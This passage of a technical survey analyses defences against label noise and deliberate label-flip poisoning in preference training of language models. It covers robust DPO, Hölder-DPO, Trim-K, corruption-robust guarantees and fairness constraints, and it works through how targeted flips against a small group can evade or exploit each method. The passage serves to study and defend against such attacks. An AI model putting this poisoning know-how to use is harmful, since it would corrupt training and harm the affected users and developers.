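For q = 0.82 this is 0.72/0.8, or 0.9, which restores the original split. Conservative DPO instead lowers the share to about 0.76. It mainly keeps the model from becoming too confident. When a pair has only one label, conservative DPO stops widening the reward gap at ln 9, or about 2.2. The robust loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training has to stop for another reason, such as conflicting labels on similar pairs.

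Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested both on GPT-2, which they trained on 10,000 pairs to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They flipped 40% of the labels at random and had a separate classifier score the results from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Clean labels | Plain loss | Conservative loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

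The robust loss did best in both rows, and the conservative loss helped only with a separate reward model. On HH-RLHF, with ε set to 0.1, robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

The theory behind robust DPO requires a known flip rate ε below one half. Robust DPO also needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as plain DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

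Newer methods still mostly target accidental errors. *PORT* (2026) adjusts the weight of individual tokens instead of whole answers. Its lead over the best whole-answer method on its main score grew from 0.03 to 0.06 as the share of randomly flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%. *PORT* also tests flips whose probability depends on the reward gap between the two answers, which is closer to the mistakes tired people make but still doesn't simulate an attack.

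The robust correction can make an attack's effect stronger, because it multiplies the distance between q and one half by 1/(1 − 2ε), whichever answer is ahead. If an attacker has turned the split into 30 to 70, robust DPO with ε = 0.1 treats it as 25 to 75. This may partly explain why a noise-tolerant version of DPO gave almost no protection in Fu and colleagues' backdoor test.

### Ignoring labels that contradict the model

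In plain DPO, a record has more weight the more it contradicts the model. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose Hölder-DPO, in which that weight eventually falls back to zero. Statisticians call such a loss redescending. In their analysis, the weight of a flipped record changes from σ(−m) to

σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)

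where γ is a setting, 2 by default. The extra factor is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, raised to the power γ, and it vanishes when the model considers that choice almost impossible. The table compares the weights at an assumed flip rate of 0.1. Only the changes within a column matter, since the overall scale of Hölder-DPO's weights is arbitrary.

| Gap in favour of the recorded choice | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Hölder-DPO |
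|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.092 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 | 0.013 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 1.118 | 0.00004 |

All gaps are zero when training starts, so every record has the same weight. The model then comes to contradict the labels that are in the minority among similar pairs. Hölder-DPO therefore has the same weakness as the loss filter. It ignores honest minority opinions along with false labels, and it ignores the honest labels wherever the attacker's labels are in the majority.

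Hölder-DPO can also estimate what share of the labels is wrong, without any trusted data. Let sᵢ be the probability that the trained model gives to the recorded choice in pair i, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all N pairs. Then

estimated share of wrong labels = 1 − [(1/N) · sum of sᵢ^γ] / [sum of sᵢ^(1+γ)]

Suppose the model gives 80 of 100 recorded choices the same high probability and the other 20 a probability near zero. Each of the 80 then has s = 1/80, the ratio of the two terms is 0.8, and the estimated share of mislabelled choices is 20%. The method would flag the 20 least probable choices as mislabelled.

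This works only if the model gives false labels very low probabilities, which Fujisawa and colleagues state as an assumption. A well-learned backdoor violates this assumption. If the model fits the 20 poisoned labels as well as the other 80, all the probabilities are equal and the estimate is zero. Difficult comparisons can make the estimate too high. If every label is correct but the model gives half the choices a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, the formula still gives an estimate of 7% wrong labels.

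In the film review test with 40% of labels flipped, the default setting estimated that 24% were wrong. About 93% of the pairs it flagged had been flipped, and it found 55% of the flips. With γ = 6, it estimated 41% and found 86% of the flips, but only 83% of its flags were correct. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which setting to trust.

Fujisawa and colleagues also tuned two larger models on OASST1, a multilingual dataset of conversations, again with 40% of labels flipped. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answer to the one in the dataset. Dr. DPO is an earlier method for noisy pairs.

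| Model | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 58.0% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 63.1% |
| NeMo 12B | 60.2% | 59.9% | 62.0% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO did best on both models, and robust DPO lost the advantage it had shown on film reviews. These experiments flipped labels only at random, so they don't show how Hölder-DPO would perform against flips chosen by an attacker.

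Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the original HH-RLHF labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved every method tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. In many of the removed pairs, both responses answered a harmful request with information the assistant should have withheld. These pairs are better described as comparisons without a good option than as false labels. Dropping them may well improve training, but the 25% estimate doesn't measure dishonest labeling.

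### Guarantees against an adversary

A stricter approach assumes that an attacker inspects the whole dataset and then alters up to a fraction α of the records in any way. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a revision of a 2024 paper, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) prove limits on the resulting damage for offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons.

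Their method first removes records with suspicious features, because this attacker can change the answers as well as the labels. It then applies a loss filter, which fits a reward model, keeps the share 1 − α of records that fit best, refits the model to those and repeats until the improvement is negligible. Similar filters did badly in the experiments described earlier. The proof succeeds because it also assumes that the data cover the relevant differences between answers well enough for unpoisoned records to reveal poisoned ones.

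| What the data must cover | How the error grows with α |
|---|---|
| Every direction in which the features of two answers can differ (uniform coverage) | Almost in proportion to α |
| The differences that matter for the policy to be learned | As α^(1/4), for small α |
| The same differences, and the average features of that policy's answers | As √α |

If the altered share α fell from 1% to 0.01%, an error that grows as √α would shrink by a factor of ten, but an error that grows as α^(1/4) would shrink only by a factor of about three. In the second and third cases, the developer also has to consider every reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them.

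Uniform coverage gives the best rate but is very demanding. The theorem requires ξ, the amount of variation in the direction where the data vary least, to be at least five times the altered share α. If each answer's features form a vector of length at most 1, the squared distance between two answers is at most 4, and that total is divided among all the directions. With 768 features, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, ξ can't exceed 4/768, or about 0.005, so the guarantee covers an altered share of at most about 0.1%.

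Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, consider an attacker who can change up to half the labels but not the prompts or answers. They combine this with a privacy measure called randomised response, which flips each label with a known probability f so that no record reveals for certain what a person chose. The developer then corrects for the flips with the same factor as robust DPO, 1/(1 − 2f). For n pairs and d features, the error is at most proportional to

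if the attacker acts before the privacy flips: G · [√α + √(d/n)/(1 − 2f)]

if the attacker acts after them: G · [√α + √(d/n)] / (1 − 2f)

where G depends on the size of the rewards. With f = 0.25, acting after the privacy flips doubles the attacker's term. The correction magnifies every recorded label, including the false ones. If the attacker acts first, the random flips reverse some of the false labels, which offsets the magnification. A company that adds noise to protect labellers' privacy therefore has more reason to secure the labels afterwards.

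Zhou and colleagues show that, for robust DPO with a log-linear policy, collecting more preference pairs shrinks the √(d/n) error term but not the attacker's term, √α. The attacker's term improves to α/ξ under uniform coverage. DPO needs good data on every policy it might learn, whereas the reinforcement learning version needs good data only on the policy it is compared with, provided that it also plans for the least favourable reward.

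These bounds are too loose to certify a real assistant. G grows exponentially with the largest possible reward gap and is about 150 for a gap of 5. Even if α is only 1%, G · √α is about 15, three times the largest gap. Zhou and colleagues also found that the 2024 version of Mandal and colleagues' proof left out this factor. The 2026 revision includes an exponential term in its theorem for uniform coverage. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and say that tests on language models are still to be done.

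### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

Trim-K, from the researchers who worked out that a label flip shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed vector βv, doesn't try to find the false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* gives every pair a flip-impact score,

s = β · ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the distance between the two answers' features. If the developer expects at most K flips, Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Swapping the two answers doesn't change the distance between them, so an attacker who only flips labels can't influence which pairs the method removes.

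Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but reduces the weights of the top K. The pair ranked r among them gets a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

In the main experiment, with K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the highest-scoring pair had a weight of about 0.09 and the 48,000th had a weight of almost 1.

The guarantee has two parts. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores and δ the highest score among the pairs that remain. The average gradient under attack then differs from the clean one by at most

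(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term is the defence bias, the error from discarding honest pairs. The second is the surviving attack, the largest effect that K flips could have among the remaining pairs. Suppose five of 100 pairs have a score of 1, the other 95 have a score of 0.2, and the attacker can flip five pairs. The defence bias is then at most 0.06, and the surviving attack is at most 0.011.

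With no defence, flipping the five highest-scoring pairs would shift the gradient by at most S/N, which is 0.05. For any set of scores, this is less than the limit on the defence bias alone, so the formula can't show that Trim-K is better than doing nothing. The researchers also prove a tighter version that uses the actual defence bias, which is small when the removed pairs would affect training in much the same way as the others. But a developer can't calculate that bias without the clean labels.

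The main experiment used log-linear policies with 384 features and 160,000 training pairs from SHP, and the attackers flipped 30% of the labels. The table shows the KL distance from a policy trained on clean data, so lower is better.

| Attack | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the pairs with the highest scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Steer towards a chosen policy (all three with a penalty for leaving the starting weights) | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

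The top row is the best possible case for Trim-K, because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the method removes. An attacker with their own goal chooses flips by direction as well as size. Against that attack, Trim-K reduced the distance by only 9.3% and Soft-Trim-K by 4.9%.

At flip rates below 20%, the bias that the defence introduces could outweigh its benefit, and most attacks in the earlier sections poisoned 5% of the data or less. The developer must also guess K. The guarantee fails if K is too low, and the method loses more honest data if K is too high. The highest-scoring pairs have the most dissimilar answers, so they probably include many that compare a helpful answer with a refusal, and an assistant particularly needs to learn from those.

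The proofs apply only to log-linear policies, because the scores stay fixed only if the features do. Tests on nonlinear policies have been only preliminary and limited to small ones. Like the other methods so far, Trim-K doesn't address poison in the imitation examples, so it isn't a substitute for using separate data for each stage.

### A small group in a large dataset

In the earlier example, 2,000 of 100,000 pairs concerned one group. If someone flips a random half of the labels on those pairs, the flip rate is 1% overall but 50% among those pairs, and their labels split about evenly whatever the honest labellers thought.

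Setting ε to the overall rate of 0.01 barely changes anything, because robust DPO turns a share of 0.5 into (0.5 − 0.01)/0.98, which is still 0.5. Setting ε to the group's true rate of 0.5 makes the denominator, 1 − 2ε, zero.

A deliberate attacker would flip only labels that favour the fair answer. Flipping 1,000 of them reduces the labels for the fair answer from 1,600 to 600 and raises those against it from 400 to 1,400. Robust DPO at ε = 0.01 then lowers the fair answer's share from 30% to 29.6%. Hölder-DPO would probably treat the 600 honest labels that still favour the fair answer as mistakes.

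The guarantees against an adversary also rely on averages, which can hide harm to a small group. Mandal and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues measure the reward the policy loses on average over all prompts. If 2% of prompts come from one group and the assistant becomes useless to that group alone, the average reward falls by only about 2%.

The group affects these guarantees through the coverage requirement. Suppose one feature differs by 1 between the fair and unfair answers in the group's pairs, and by 0 in all other pairs. Variation along that feature is 0.02, so ξ is at most 0.02. For an attack on 1% of the data, the attacker's term under uniform coverage, α/ξ, is then at least 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which equals the poisoning rate within the group. Mandal and colleagues require ξ to be at least 5α, so their guarantee would not cover any attack on more than 0.4% of the dataset, or 400 pairs.

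Researchers have only recently begun to test training methods on label noise concentrated in particular subgroups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), a study of classifiers, corrupts up to 60% of the labels in minority subgroups and none elsewhere, and describes this kind of noise as previously overlooked.

An attacker can use false labels to exploit training methods that prioritize the worst-off group. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes one such method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which gives more weight to groups with high loss. A group whose labels split 80 to 20 has an average loss of at least 0.50, and one whose labels split evenly has a loss of at least 0.69. If an attacker creates the even split, training cannot bring the group's loss down to the others' level. The method would therefore keep adding weight to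 the poisoned labels, as happened when Chang and colleagues attacked classifiers with fairness constraints.

A guarantee for the worst-off group under arbitrary label corruption exists only for a very simple model, a single artificial neuron. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) proves that an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best result for that model.

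### Fairness constraints on the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add group constraints to the training of a reward model. For each group, they measure how strongly the model agrees with the recorded labels:

match rate = average of σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)) over the group's pairs

Training minimises the usual loss subject to a limit on the gap between each group's match rate and that of a reference group. The penalty on a gap rises while the gap exceeds its limit. Using a single reference group means that 41 groups require 40 comparisons instead of 820. Choi and colleagues call this version demographic parity, but it measures agreement with labels, unlike the demographic parity difference used earlier, which measures who gets an answer. Another version makes the comparison separately for correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs, and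 a third makes it among people who share an attribute such as age.

Choi and colleagues prove that the reward model's fairness carries over to the assistant. If a developer tunes one policy with the constrained reward model and another in the same way with an ordinary reward model, the first is at most slightly less fair than the second by their measure.

The reward models were trained on PRISM, a preference dataset grouped by demographic attributes, and tested on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. The table shows results on questions where the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information.

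| Model | Bias, original | Bias, constrained | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the comparison is with the original language model, not a reward model trained without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary preference training.

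The experiments didn't include poisoned labels. The constraint measures agreement with the recorded labels, so an attacker who changes those labels also changes what counts as fair. An example with the same group of 2,000 pairs assumes an honest majority of 80% in every group and a reward model that learns each group's split separately. If a share p of a group's labels favours the fair answer, the fitted match rate is p² + (1 − p)².

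| Labels flipped | Labels for the fair answer | Match rate, target group | Match rate, other groups | Effect of the constraint on the target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 68% | 68% | None |
| 400 | 60% | 52% | 68% | Pushes towards the fair answer |
| 700 | 45% | 50.5% | 68% | Pushes towards the unfair answer |
| 1,200 | 20% | 68% | 68% | None |

After 400 flips, most of the group's labels are still honest, and the constraint helps because the easiest way to raise the group's match rate is to make the reward model favour the fair answer more strongly. After 700 flips, most of the labels are false, and the same constraint makes the reward model more confident in the unfair answer. Even complete confidence would raise the match rate only to 55%, so a strict constraint would also weaken the preference for fair answers in every other group. After 1,200 flips, or 1.2% of the dataset,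 the reward model favours the unfair answer for this group as strongly as it favours the fair one for everyone else, so there is no gap in match rates for the constraint to correct.

A developer could avoid this by measuring each group's match rate on a separate set of carefully checked pairs, but that set would have to be fairly large. In Choi and colleagues' guarantee, the sampling error is proportional to √(ln(1/η)/n), where n is the number of pairs in the smallest group and η is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If η is 5% and the constant of proportionality is 1, the error is about 24 percentage points with 50 checked pairs per group and 5 points with about 1,200.
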